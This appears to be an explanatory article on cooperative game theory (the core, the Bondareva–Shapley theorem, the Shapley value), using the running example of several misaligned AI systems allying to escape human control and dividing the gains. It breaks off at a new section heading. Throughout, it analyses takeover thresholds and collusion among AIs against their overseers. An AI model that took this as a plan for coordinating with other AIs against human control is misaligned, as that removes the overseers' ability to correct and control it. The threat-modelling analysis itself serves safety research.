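# Stable division of gains in coalitions of AI systems: the core, the Shapley value and empty cores

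## The question and the model used to study it

Cooperative game theory starts from what each group of players could obtain by acting together and studies how the members might divide the proceeds. The usual examples are human ones, such as a firm and its workers, voters in a committee, or traders in a market. Since at least 2009, writers on artificial intelligence have also encountered this mathematics. Several AI systems with different goals might gain by acting together, possibly at the expense of the people who run them. They would then have to split the gains, and it is not obvious that any split would be stable.

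The economist Robin Hanson described a version of the problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, at a meetup. Yudkowsky (2009) listed it in *Timeless Decision Theory* among the decision problems he could not solve. Ten selfish agents must divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them vote themselves a sixth each, which leaves the other four with nothing. Two of the six then notice that the four outsiders would settle for very little. They offer the four an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves. The deal passes because all six members of the new majority gain: the pair go from a sixth to a quarter, and the four go from nothing to an eighth. The other four members of the original majority now have nothing, so two of the agents holding an eighth can propose a new majority with them in which each member gets a sixth. That deal passes too, and the pair who broke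 up the first majority get nothing.

Even an equal split is unstable. If each of the ten held a tenth, any six could vote to take a sixth each. Yudkowsky wrote that some other majority can always make all its members better off than they are under the current one, and a commenter on his post pointed out that cooperative game theorists call this an "empty core". Hanson had drawn the hopeful conclusion that AIs would never manage to overturn a constitution they shared with humans, but Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on that.

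### Why AI systems might have gains to divide

Suppose several companies each build a very capable AI system, and each system ends up misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. These goals need not match. Some people find this reassuring because, if the systems have no loyalty to each other, perhaps humans can have them supervise one another and reward whichever one informs on the rest.

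The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against that hope. In its scenario, the systems are about equally capable, outgrow their overseers, and all see that they would collectively do better without human control. So they ally, although none of them cares about the others. The essay sketches two classical ways this could happen. If good reasoners reason alike, each AI could predict the others' choices by looking at its own. Or the AIs could learn to read each other's code and jointly build a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of theirs.

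On either route, the AI systems are supposed to share the winnings "honestly" or "fairly" once humans are out of the way, but this requires a standard of fairness. A weighted sum needs weights, and every system would like its own weight to be larger. The essay concedes in a footnote that setting up the joint successor may not be trivial, and answers that humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as international treaties. That is some reason to expect an agreement, but it leaves open which agreement the systems would reach and whether two of them could do better with a separate one.

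AI systems might have to divide compute (the processing hardware they run on), territory, or influence over institutions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers AI systems bargaining over the resources of space, and argues that greater intelligence would not by itself ensure agreement. Two systems can each apply a reasonable rule for dividing things and still clash because the rules give different divisions. They could try to agree on a rule first, but any rule favors one side, so choosing one is another division problem, which raises the same difficulty again. The article allows that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to deliberate their way to a rule they can all accept, but argues that this isn't guaranteed.

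Whether humans should want the AIs to fail at this is a separate question. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from collusion, in which agents cooperate where people did not want them to. Misaligned AIs that divided their gains smoothly would be colluding. If they tried to agree on a division and failed, that would be conflict, which could also harm humans.

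### Two parties, and then three

Much of what is peculiar about Hanson's pie disappears when there are only two agents. Manea (2017), in *Cooperative Games*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, has two players splitting a dollar, where each has something to fall back on. Say the first could get 20 cents alone and the second 30. Then any split that gives the first player between 20 and 70 cents is safe, in the sense that neither player would do better by walking away. The two may well quarrel over where in that range to settle, and the quarrel can be ruinous. Still, all either of them can do is take the deal or go it alone. (If their fallbacks added up to more than a dollar, they would have no reason to deal with each other in the first place.)

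With three players, any two can leave together. Manea gives the simplest case, the three-player majority game, in which any two players can take control of a unit of output and share it as they like. If everyone gets a third, two of them can drop the other and take half each. The dropped player then has a reason to offer one of them more than half to switch. In *Multi-person cooperative games*, Colman quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed around the turn of the twentieth century that a majority can outvote an individual in a group of three but not in a pair.

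The number of groups that a stable division has to satisfy also grows quickly with the number of players. If a player alone counts as a group, two players can form three groups, three can form seven, and ten can form 1,023.

When many parties negotiate an agreement, some of them may make a separate deal, so the possible outcomes are not limited to everybody signing or everybody getting the default. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, starts with a bargaining model that allows only those two outcomes. He then calls it inadequate for his subject, agents who cooperate without being able to communicate, because any group of players could split off. The same applies to AIs dividing gains and to human politics. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 4 and 5*, motivates a model of coalitions that vote on how to divide a pie and on their own membership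 with two cases, a three-player game of dividing a dollar and the eliminations in the Soviet Politburo.

### The three-AI game

Three AIs, A, B and C, are enough to show most of what can happen. The table gives the total gain that each group of them could secure, in two versions that differ in one entry.

| Who acts together | Three-AI game | Stronger-pair version |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 0 | 0 |
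| A and B | 90 | 96 |
| A and C | 80 | 80 |
| B and C | 70 | 70 |
| A, B and C | 120 | 120 |

The units represent computing capacity, or anything else that the AIs all want and can transfer to each other. An AI that acts against human control alone gains nothing, perhaps because the humans stop it. Two acting together gain something, and all three gain more. A is the most useful partner, since B and C would each rather pair with A than with each other. The numbers are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

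The three AIs are the *players*. A *coalition* is any subset of the players that can act together, such as A and B, written AB. The *grand coalition*, ABC, contains all the players. The table is a *characteristic function*, a rule v(S) that gives the total gain coalition S can secure by itself. For example, v(AB) = 90 means that A and B can obtain 90 between them without C's help. In Hanson's pie, any six or more of the ten agents get the whole pie, so v(S) = 1 for coalitions of at least six agents and v(S) = 0 for smaller ones.

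A single number per coalition is enough only because the model assumes *transferable utility*, which means that players can pass gains to one another one for one, as they could pass money. A and B can then split their 90 in any way they like, such as 45 and 45 or 80 and 10. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham note in *Coalitional Game Theory* that the assumption holds whenever the payoffs are in a universal currency.

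An *imputation* is a division of the whole gain that gives each player at least what it could get alone. Each player here can get 0 alone, so any three non-negative shares that add up to 120 form an imputation. For example, A could get 60, B 35 and C 25, or A could get all 120. The condition is weak because it doesn't guarantee a pair of players what the two could get together.

A coalition, such as a pair, *blocks* a division if it could give every one of its members more by acting alone. With transferable utility, the test is to compare the sum of the members' shares with v(S). If the sum is smaller, the coalition S can leave, give each member its old share, and divide the remainder among them.

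An equal split gives A, B and C 40 each. A and B then hold 80 between them but could get 90 alone, for example 45 each, so they block the split. A and C also hold 80, exactly what they could get by leaving, so they have no reason to leave. B and C would lose 10 between them if they left.

The walkout by A and B reduces the total from 120 to 90, which gives C room to win them back. (In Hanson's pie, by contrast, the six lose nothing by shutting out the other four.) Suppose C offers A and B 46 each and keeps 28. A and B now have no reason to leave, because their combined 92 is more than the 90 they could get as a pair. But A and C hold only 74 and could get 80 together, so they block. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks. The three-AI game has such a division, though neither of the two tried so far is one. Raising what A and B can get as a pair from 90 to 96 leaves the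 core empty.

### What the table takes for granted

In the model, everyone is assumed to know every entry in the table. Real AI systems would have to estimate what each coalition could achieve, and their estimates could differ. The table's two columns show that even a small difference can cause problems. If A and B believe their pair is worth 96 while C believes it is worth 90, C will dismiss some of their threats to leave as bluffs when A and B mean them. The Center on Long-Term Risk article describes the same kind of problem, in which one side believes its threat is credible, the other thinks it is a bluff, and the conflict escalates.

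The model also assumes that deals are binding. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) uses this assumption to distinguish the two branches of game theory. In non-cooperative theory, players can reach only agreements that enforce themselves, whereas cooperative theory mostly takes it as given that a coalition has formed and has certain payoffs available. This suits business partners, whose agreements a court can enforce. AIs that had just thrown off human control would no longer have courts to rely on, so once A and B had taken their 90, something else would have to stop A from keeping all of it.

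Computing capacity can move from one owner to another without losing much of its value to the parties, but territory or influence may not. If a region is worth 50 to A and 10 to B, A loses 50 by handing it over and B gains only 10. A single total per coalition no longer describes this situation, which requires the full list of payoff combinations that each coalition could produce. Treutlein works in this more general setting.

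The table also assumes that A and B get 90 whatever C does. Serrano points out that the standard formulation implicitly assumes outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from achieving its payoffs. But an excluded AI might sabotage the other two or warn the humans. What A and B can secure would then depend on how C responds, and one has to assume either that C does the worst it can to them or that it acts for its own benefit. In Treutlein's model, a stable division can exist under one assumption about outsiders and fail to exist under another.

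Finally, the table does not include the humans, except as the reason a lone AI gets 0. This choice matters, and people who argue about these scenarios make it differently. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* in effect defends leaving the humans out, because they could neither predict the AIs well enough to negotiate with them nor verify what they were signing. A commenter under *Why not wait on AI risk*, a discussion of Hanson's views, also expected the AIs to gang up on the humans, but considered a coalition of the humans with all of the AIs except one. The commenter allowed that this might happen, then asked who would be excluded next.

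### Superrationality

*Superrationality* is often suggested as a way around all this. It is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's term for choosing on the assumption that agents who reason as you do will reach the same choice. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a game he put to twenty friends by letter. Each would get $57 if all of them cooperated and $19 if all of them defected, but any one of them would earn more by defecting, whatever the others did. He argued that equally rational people in the same position must reach the same answer, so the only real options are that everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and the first is better. Fourteen of the twenty defected. The argument depends on symmetry, since all twenty faced the same choice and stood to get the same $57. A, B and C are in different positions. Each may well conclude that AIs like itself will join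 the alliance, and still not know whether joining means 40 each or a split that gives A more. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposes that superrational cooperators should all maximize the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's goals. But Treutlein shows that every efficient compromise comes from maximizing some such sum, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing who gets what. He concludes that superrational cooperators still have a bargaining problem to solve.

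## The core, and when it is empty

The core is the oldest formal answer to which divisions are stable. Serrano traces it to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 looked for "final settlements" among traders, meaning allocations that no group could improve on by dealing separately. Donald Gillies brought the idea into game theory in the 1950s as a tool for studying a different solution. According to Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook chapter *The Core* (1994), Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik then developed it as a solution in its own right.

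Write N for the grand coalition, xᵢ for player i's share, and x(S) for the sum of the shares that the members of S receive. A division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

- x(N) = v(N), so the shares add up to the whole gain.
- x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, so each coalition receives at least what it could secure by itself.

The second condition rules out blocking. A single player counts as a coalition, so every core division is also an imputation. Because all these conditions are linear, the average of two core divisions is also a core division.

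### Solving the three-AI game

In the three-AI game, A and B together must receive at least 90 of the 120, so C can have at most 30. A and C must receive at least 80, so B can have at most 40. B and C must receive at least 70, so A can have at most 50. These limits add up to exactly 120, so the AIs can divide the whole gain only if each gets its maximum. The only division in the core is therefore 50 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C, which gives each pair exactly what it could get by leaving.

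By the same reasoning, a division in the core never gives a player more than the amount by which the total would fall if that player stayed out, however many players there are. Without A, the other two could still get 70, which is 50 less than the grand coalition gets, so A can get at most 50 in the core.

In the stronger-pair version, A and B could get 96 by themselves, so C can have at most 24. The limits for A and B are still 50 and 40. The three limits add up to 114, but there are 120 units to divide, so at least one AI must exceed its limit and the core is empty. Suppose the AIs give C its 24 and split the other 96 into 54 for A and 42 for B. Then B and C hold 66 but could get 70 by themselves, and A and C hold 78 but could get 80. Moving units between A and B doesn't help, because if they hold more than 90 together, C and one of them have a reason to leave.

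Lowering AB's value from 90 to 84 raises C's limit to 36 and creates six units of slack. A can then get anything from 44 to 50, B from 34 to 40 and C from 30 to 36, as long as the shares add up to 120. So there are many stable divisions when the pair is worth 84, one when it is worth 90, and none when it is worth more. The pair's value affects which divisions are stable even if the pair never acts alone.

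### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

With more than three players, adding up the individual limits is no longer a sufficient test. In a case adapted from an exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein's chapter, four AIs can get 1 together. One of them, the leader, can get ¾ with any single partner, and the other three can get ¾ without the leader. Whichever AI stays out, the rest can still get ¾, so no AI can have more than ¼. The four limits add up to exactly 1, so only an equal split satisfies them. But under an equal split the leader and any one partner hold ½ between them and could get ¾ by themselves, so they block it and the core is empty.

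Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, independently found a test that works for any number of players. Give each coalition S a weight λ(S) between 0 and 1, chosen so that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. These are *balancing weights*. The theorem is that the core is non-empty if and only if, for every choice of balancing weights,

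Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N),

where the sum runs over all coalitions. A game that passes this test is *balanced*.

Manea explains the weights as a timetable. Each player has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions it belongs to. A coalition S is active only when all its members are working in it, and if it is active for a fraction λ(S) of the time, it produces that fraction of v(S). In the three-AI game, each AI could spend half the year working with each of the other two. The game is balanced if no such timetable produces more than everyone working together all year.

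For three players, there are only five timetables to check besides the one where everyone works together throughout.

| Timetable | Three-AI game | Stronger-pair version |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair active half the time | 45 + 40 + 35 = 120 | 48 + 40 + 35 = 123 |
| A and B together, C alone | 90 | 96 |
| A and C together, B alone | 80 | 80 |
| B and C together, A alone | 70 | 70 |
| Everyone alone | 0 | 0 |

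The grand coalition produces 120. In the original game, no timetable produces more, but rotating the pairs produces the same amount, so the core is a single point. In the stronger-pair version, rotating the pairs produces 123, so the core is empty.

Other timetables, such as one that mixes pairs with time alone, are averages of those above and can't produce more than the best of them. *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) describes a collection of coalitions with balancing weights as a generalized partition. In an ordinary partition, each player belongs to one group full time. One only has to check the minimal collections, which lose their balancing weights if any coalition is removed. Each contains at most as many coalitions as there are players. For the leader and its three possible partners, the relevant weights are ⅓ on each pair containing the leader and ⅔ on the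 other three AIs together. The weights add up to 5/3. Since each of these coalitions can get ¾, the weighted total is 5/4, which is more than the 1 that all four could get together.

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose a division x is in the core, and take any balancing weights λ. Each v(S) is at most x(S), so the timetable produces at most Σ λ(S) x(S). This sum counts each player's share once for every coalition the player belongs to, multiplied by that coalition's weight. Those weights add up to 1 for each player, so the sum equals the total of everyone's shares, which is v(N). Therefore, no timetable can produce more than the grand coalition.

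For the other direction, Manea uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Imagine an outside sponsor who wants to keep the grand coalition together by choosing shares that minimize the total x(N) while giving every coalition S at least v(S). The core is non-empty exactly when this minimum budget is no more than v(N). Every linear program has a paired problem, called its dual. Here the dual is to find the balancing weights that maximize Σ λ(S) v(S), the output of the timetable. By the duality theorem, the two problems have the same optimal value. So if no timetable produces more than v(N), the sponsor can satisfy every coalition with v(N), and the core is non-empty.

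In the stronger-pair version, the sponsor would need 123 to pay A 53, B 43 and C 27, which gives the pairs exactly 96, 80 and 70. The AIs have only 120, and the shortfall of 3 is one possible measure of how far the game is from stability.

Duality also means that there is always a short proof of whether a stable division exists. The proof is either a stable division itself or a timetable that produces more than the whole group can. AI systems that agreed on the table of values could check either proof easily. But if the core is empty, better reasoning would not help them find a stable division, because none exists.

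The test is simple when the AIs are interchangeable, so that a coalition's value depends only on its size. If a division is in the core, so is every version of it with the shares swapped among the AIs. The average of all these versions is the equal split, and averages of core divisions are also in the core. It is therefore enough to check the equal split, and the core is non-empty if and only if no smaller group has a higher gain *per member* than the grand coalition. Osborne and Rubinstein give an example that Shapley took from the 1948 film *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre*. An expedition finds treasure, and each piece takes two people to carry. Six people can carry three pieces, or half a piece per person, and an equal split is stable. Five people can carry only two pieces, or 0.4 per person. Under an equal split, any pair could do better by leaving with one piece, so the core is empty.

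### Veto players and k-of-n takeovers

In many takeover scenarios, a group of AIs either has enough power to take control or doesn't. Game theorists call this a *simple game*. Each coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it doesn't, and the grand coalition, which includes every player, wins. A *veto player* is a player who belongs to every winning coalition.

A simple game has a non-empty core only if it has a veto player. Suppose it has no veto player. Then for each player, the others can win without that player, so any division in the core must give them the whole prize and leave that player nothing. This holds for every player, so everyone gets zero, which contradicts the requirement that the shares add up to 1.

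If there are veto players, any division that gives them the whole prize is in the core. Every winning coalition includes all the veto players, so it already receives the whole prize, and a losing coalition would get nothing on its own. Every other player must get zero, because the rest could win without that player and keep that player's share.

Now suppose that any k of n AIs are enough to take control. If k is less than n, any one AI can be left out, so no AI has a veto and no division is stable. Hanson's pie, in which six votes out of ten are enough, is an example. If all n are needed, every AI has a veto and every division is in the core, including one that gives everything to a single AI, because any smaller group would get nothing by leaving.

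These results hold however close k is to n. To satisfy every group of k, a sponsor would have to give each AI a share of 1/k, for a total of n/k. For Hanson's pie, that is about 1.67 pies. If 99 AIs out of 100 were needed, the total would be only about 1.01 pies, but the core would still be empty. A safeguard that raised the requirement from 99 to all 100 would make a successful alliance harder to assemble, but it would also make stable divisions possible.

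When AIs have unequal power, some of them can hold a veto at lower thresholds. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in lecture slides also titled *The Core*, consider a 100-seat parliament in which four parties hold 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats and must divide $100 million. If a bill needs 51 votes, the largest party can win with any one of the others, and the three smaller parties can win without it. Nobody has a veto, and the core is empty. If a bill needs 80 votes, it can't pass without both of the two largest parties. Any split of the money between those two is stable, and the two smallest parties get nothing, although one of them must still vote for the bill.

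That outcome may look too harsh on the small parties, and the problem is clearer with a single veto player. Suppose A controls the only usable supply of computer chips and needs either B or C as a partner. In the core, A gets everything, because if B received any share, A and C could take the whole prize and divide B's share between them. B and C could refuse to help until A gave them both a share, but the core depends only on what a group could gain by leaving, not on the damage it could do by holding out. Their refusal therefore doesn't count as blocking, since the two of them get 0 without A.

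A pure contest over a fixed stock of resources has the same difficulty as a k-of-n takeover. Whatever a coalition S secures, everyone outside it loses, so v(S) + v(N \ S) = v(N). A core division would have to give both sides at least their value, and since those values use up the total, each coalition would get exactly what it could secure alone. Every coalition's value would then equal the sum of what its members could get individually. The core is therefore empty whenever some coalition can secure more than its members could separately, as Osborne and Rubinstein note in an exercise.

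### When every additional member is worth more

Some games always have a stable division. Pick two coalitions, S and T, and write S ∪ T for everyone who is in at least one of them and S ∩ T for everyone who is in both. A game is *convex* if the following holds whichever two one picks:

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T).

An equivalent condition that is easier to picture is that a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Moldovanu and Winter call this increasing returns to scale for cooperation and say the usual name may be misleading.

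The three-AI game is not convex, because A adds 90 by joining B but only 50 by joining B and C together. If each pair were worth half as much (45, 40 and 35) and all three together could still get 120, A would add 45 by joining B and 85 by joining B and C together. B and C would also each add more by joining the other two than by joining just one, so this version is convex.

A stable division of a convex game is easy to construct. The players join one at a time, in any order, and each is paid what it adds when it joins. With the order A, B, C, the halved version pays A 0, B 45 and C 75. No coalition blocks this division. For example, A and C together receive at least their value of 40, because in a convex game C adds at least as much when it joins A and B as it would add to A alone. The same reasoning applies to any coalition and any order.

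Different orders can give very different stable divisions. Reversing the order in this example gives 0 to C, 35 to B and 85 to A, which is also in the core. Shapley showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965) that the average of the divisions from all possible orders, now called the Shapley value, lies at the center of the core of a convex game.

Convexity guarantees a core but isn't required for one, since the original three-AI game has a core without being convex. If a takeover needs k of n AIs, returns increase only up to the kth member, and further members add nothing. Whether a stable division exists may therefore depend on what the last few AIs contribute. The alliance may hold together if they make an uncertain takeover much more likely to succeed, but the other AIs have a reason to cut them out if the takeover could easily succeed without them.

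The core is also never empty in a market where each AI owns some inputs, such as chips and electricity, and can turn inputs into a common output with diminishing returns. If a timetable has an AI using different amounts of inputs in different coalitions, the grand coalition can give it the average of those amounts all the time. Because returns diminish, using the average steadily produces at least as much as alternating between the different amounts. The grand coalition can therefore match any timetable, so the core is non-empty by the Bondareva–Shapley theorem.

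A stable division of a market's gains can still be very uneven. Suppose two AIs each own a data center, three others each own a power plant, and a data center with a power plant produces one unit of output. In a stable division, any data center owner and any power plant owner must together get at least one unit, since otherwise the two could leave and produce it themselves. Only two units can be produced in total, so the only stable division gives one unit to each data center owner and nothing to the power plant owners. One power plant is always left over, and if either of the other power plant owners were paid anything, its owner would offer to take less.

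### Goals that cannot be traded one for one

All these results assume transferable utility. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) extends the core to games without it, in which each coalition has a set of achievable payoff combinations instead of a single total. An outcome the grand coalition can achieve is in the core if no coalition has an option that all its members prefer.

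Scarf's *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967) extended half of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem to games without transferable utility by proving that every balanced game has a non-empty core. A game is balanced if, for every collection of coalitions that has balancing weights, the grand coalition can deliver any list of payoffs, one for each player, that each coalition in the collection could by itself deliver to its own members. Serrano points out that this condition is sufficient but not necessary for a non-empty core, whereas with transferable utility it is both.

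The proof is harder because there is no longer a single budget to minimize. Shapley's 1972 paper proves the result using a generalization of Sperner's lemma, a result about labeling the corners of small triangles inside a larger one. The paper also describes an economy that always passes the test. Its members trade and produce, and none of them ranks a blend of two bundles of goods below both originals.

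Restricting transfers can make the core empty. In the original three-AI game, suppose the grand coalition must give everyone 40, while pairs remain free to divide their gains. A and B can then leave and take 45 each. A division of 50, 40 and 30 would have kept them in, but the rule excludes it, so no division the grand coalition can use is stable.

Diminishing returns to wealth, by contrast, don't by themselves invalidate the earlier calculations. If the gains are certain and divisible and each AI always wants more, a coalition can make all its members better off exactly when it can give them all more resources, however much less each AI values its hundredth unit than its first. Diminishing returns start to matter when the gains are uncertain.

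The essay *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer a modest sure gain to a gamble with a higher average payoff. It suggests the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. Humans could then buy off misaligned AIs cheaply, because such an AI would choose a likely small payment over a less likely takeover. But the same trait could also make it easier for AIs to ally with one another. In the stronger-pair version, suppose the pairs' values are averages, so that A and B's 96 is an 80 percent chance of 120, while all three together would get 120 for certain. With α = 0.01 per unit, A would give up a sure 50 only for at least 67.7 units in the event of success, and B would give up a sure 40 only for at least 53.1. Together they would need 120.8, slightly more than the 120 they could win, so they stay in the three-way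 coalition. The other two pairs have lower chances of success and are further from leaving. The division of 50, 40 and 30 is therefore stable, even though the core would be empty for risk-neutral AIs.

An AI with modest goals could have a similar effect. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving AIs what they want when those wants are easy to satisfy, so that the AIs have less reason to rebel. Other AIs could do the same. Suppose C has no use for more than 10 units. In the stronger-pair version, A could get 60, B 50 and C 10. A and B together get more than the 96 they could get by leaving, and neither can tempt C away, because C already has all it wants. But C also has no reason to refuse an offer, so the division is stable only if C stays when it is indifferent.

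An AI that values only total control, and places no value on a share, is at the other extreme. Suppose all three AIs are like this and agree in advance that A will end up in charge. B and C could overthrow the arrangement together, but only one of them could then take control, so they can't both gain. No pair blocks the outcome, so it is in the core, as it would be if B or C were in charge. But the two losers get nothing from the alliance, so they have no reason to join it.

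Such AIs could still bargain over *chances* of control. If all three are certain to succeed together, and each pair would succeed with a probability equal to its value divided by 120, the chances divide in the same way as computing capacity. In the original game, the only stable arrangement is a lottery that gives A a 5/12 chance of winning, B a 1/3 chance and C a 1/4 chance. In the stronger-pair version, no lottery is stable. A lottery also requires the losers to accept the result, but after the draw, a losing AI that wants only total control has nothing left to gain by accepting it.

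### What the core leaves open

When the core contains many divisions, its definition gives no reason to expect one over another. If a takeover needs every AI, each could insist on a stable division that gives it nearly everything, and talks could collapse even though no subgroup could do better on its own.

Even when the core contains only one division, players who start from another division may not move to it. Suppose each AI in the original three-AI game starts with 40. A and B can leave and take 45 each, but no coalition can move straight to 50, 40 and 30 with all its members gaining, because B would still have 40 and C would lose 10. Grabisch and Sudhölter (2020), in *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness*, call a core "stable" only if each imputation outside it is dominated by some core division, meaning that a coalition could enforce its part of the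 core division and make all its members better off. The core of the three-AI game is not stable in this sense, although nobody has a reason to leave its one division once the AIs have reached it.

Whether the AIs reach a core division depends on how they bargain. Manea describes a procedure that economists Motty Perry and Philip Reny designed in 1994 to lead to the core. At any moment, any player may propose a coalition and a division of its gains. The proposal becomes binding once every member accepts, and the members can then leave with their shares or wait for a better offer. Perry and Reny studied equilibria in which each player's behavior depends only on who is still present and which proposals are pending or binding. Every such equilibrium ends in a core division, which in the three-AI game is 50, 40 and 30. The stronger-pair version has no equilibrium of this kind, so their analysis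 does not predict an outcome.

Serrano describes an empty core as a situation of "strong instability", because whatever is proposed to the grand coalition, some coalition can block it. We can't tell from this whether the AIs would keep breaking up and regrouping, settle for a smaller alliance, or accept an imperfect division because leaving was too much trouble. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the definition of the core ignores what happens after a coalition leaves, even though the remaining players may respond. In the stronger-pair version, A and B can always threaten to leave with 96, but C would then have nothing, and so a good reason to make one of them a better offer.

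## The Shapley value, and why it can be unstable

A division is in the core if no group would do better by leaving, and a game may have many such divisions or none. In his 1953 doctoral dissertation, Lloyd Shapley listed conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only one division, now called the *Shapley value*, meets them all. A player's *marginal contribution* is the amount it adds to the total when it joins the players already present. Under the Shapley value, each player receives the average of its marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could join. Every game with transferable utility has a Shapley value, even if its core is empty.

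### Four conditions for a fair division

Serrano gives Shapley's conditions, or axioms, as follows:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to v(N), the whole gain.
- *Symmetry*: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if the same players face two games, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two.

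(The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* has only three axioms, because it folds efficiency and the null-player condition into one.)

Efficiency means that A, B and C divide all 120 units among themselves. The null-player condition gives a share of zero to any AI that adds no value to any coalition it joins.

Under symmetry, an AI can't claim a larger share because it wants the computing capacity more or would lose less if the talks failed, although a tough negotiator would use both arguments. Being larger doesn't by itself justify a larger share either. Serrano describes a 100-seat parliament in which two parties hold 46 seats each, a third holds 5, and three more hold one each. Any two of the three largest parties have a majority, and the one-seat parties never change the result. The three largest parties therefore get a third each, and the others get nothing. By the same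 logic, an AI with a twentieth of the hardware could be entitled to as much as one with nearly half.

Curello and Jindani (2025), in *Bargaining with transfers*, explain additivity as requiring that no player gain or lose because the players consider two problems jointly. If the AIs have computing capacity and territory to divide, each must end up with the same total whether they negotiate over the two together or separately.

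### Calculating the shares

With n players, player i's Shapley value is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before i. They can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

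Three AIs can join in six orders, which are few enough to list.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 35 |

The Shapley value is therefore 45 for A, 40 for B and 35 for C.

To show that no other division satisfies the axioms, Manea breaks the game into simpler ones. In each simpler game, a coalition earns 1 if it contains all the members of a particular group T, and 0 otherwise. The first three axioms require the members of T to share the 1 equally and everyone else to get nothing. Any game is a weighted sum of these simpler games in exactly one way, so additivity then determines the division for every game.

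In the three-AI game, the weights are 90 for the group AB, 80 for AC and 70 for BC. These add up to 240, but the grand coalition ABC earns only 120, so its weight is −120. A receives half of 90, half of 80 and a third of −120, which comes to 45 + 40 − 40 = 45. The same calculation gives 40 for B and 35 for C.

### A fair division that A and B would block

The Shapley value gives A and B a total of 85, but they could get 90 by leaving together, so they block it, even though the game has a stable division of 50, 40 and 30. C gets 35, which is 5 more than it can get in the core. Its share is higher because the Shapley value also counts the 80 that C would add to A alone and the 70 it would add to B alone, even though C adds only 30 when A and B are already together.

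C could keep A and B from leaving by giving them 5 units. If they shared these equally, A, B and C would have 47.5, 42.5 and 30. But A and C would then have 77.5 together and could get 80 by leaving, so B would have to give A another 2.5. The division would then be 50, 40 and 30.

The Shapley value can also be unstable when the core contains more than one division. If only AB's value changes and the rest of the table stays the same, the Shapley value is stable only while AB is worth 82.5 or less. Between 82.5 and 90, stable divisions exist, but the Shapley value isn't one of them. Above 90, no division is stable. In the stronger-pair version, the Shapley value gives 46 to A, 41 to B and 33 to C. A and B together get 9 less than the 96 they could get by leaving, and A and C get 1 less than their 80.

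### One AI that the others cannot replace

The core and the Shapley value differ more when one player is indispensable. Suppose a takeover worth 120 needs A and either B or C. The core gives A everything, as it did when A controlled the only supply of chips. The Shapley value gives A 80, because A adds 120 in the two-thirds of orders where it doesn't join first. B and C get 20 each, because each adds 120 only when it joins second, after A, which happens in one order out of six.

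Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, finds the same proportions in a market for gloves, where a left and a right glove together are worth a dollar and an unpaired glove is worth nothing. If one trader has a left glove and two others have one right glove each, the first gets two thirds of the dollar and the other two get a sixth each.

A and B together get 100 under this division but could get 120 without C, so it is blocked too. The core captures the competition between B and C, who can undercut each other until neither gets anything.

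But the core ignores the power that B and C would have if they held out together. Shapley points out that traders on the crowded side of a market, facing ruin, might agree to withhold some of their gloves, and that the threat would be credible. The Shapley value doesn't model this maneuver, but it gives the traders some credit for being able to attempt it. If B and C bound themselves to negotiate as a single party, A would need that party's agreement, and an equal split would leave A with 60. The Shapley value gives A 80, which lies between 60 and the 120 A gets if B and C undercut each other. Which figure is the better forecast depends on whether B and C can make a binding agreement before A strikes a separate deal with one of them.

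The gap between the core and the Shapley value shrinks in large markets. With two data centers and three power plants, the core gives each data center owner 1 unit and each power plant owner nothing, whereas the Shapley value gives them 0.65 and about 0.23. If there are always twice as many power plants as data centers, a data center owner's Shapley value is 0.67 with one data center, 0.73 with two and 0.80 with four, and it approaches 1 as the market grows. The choice between the core and the Shapley value therefore matters most when there are only a few players, as in most stories about an alliance of powerful AIs.

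### When the fair division is also stable

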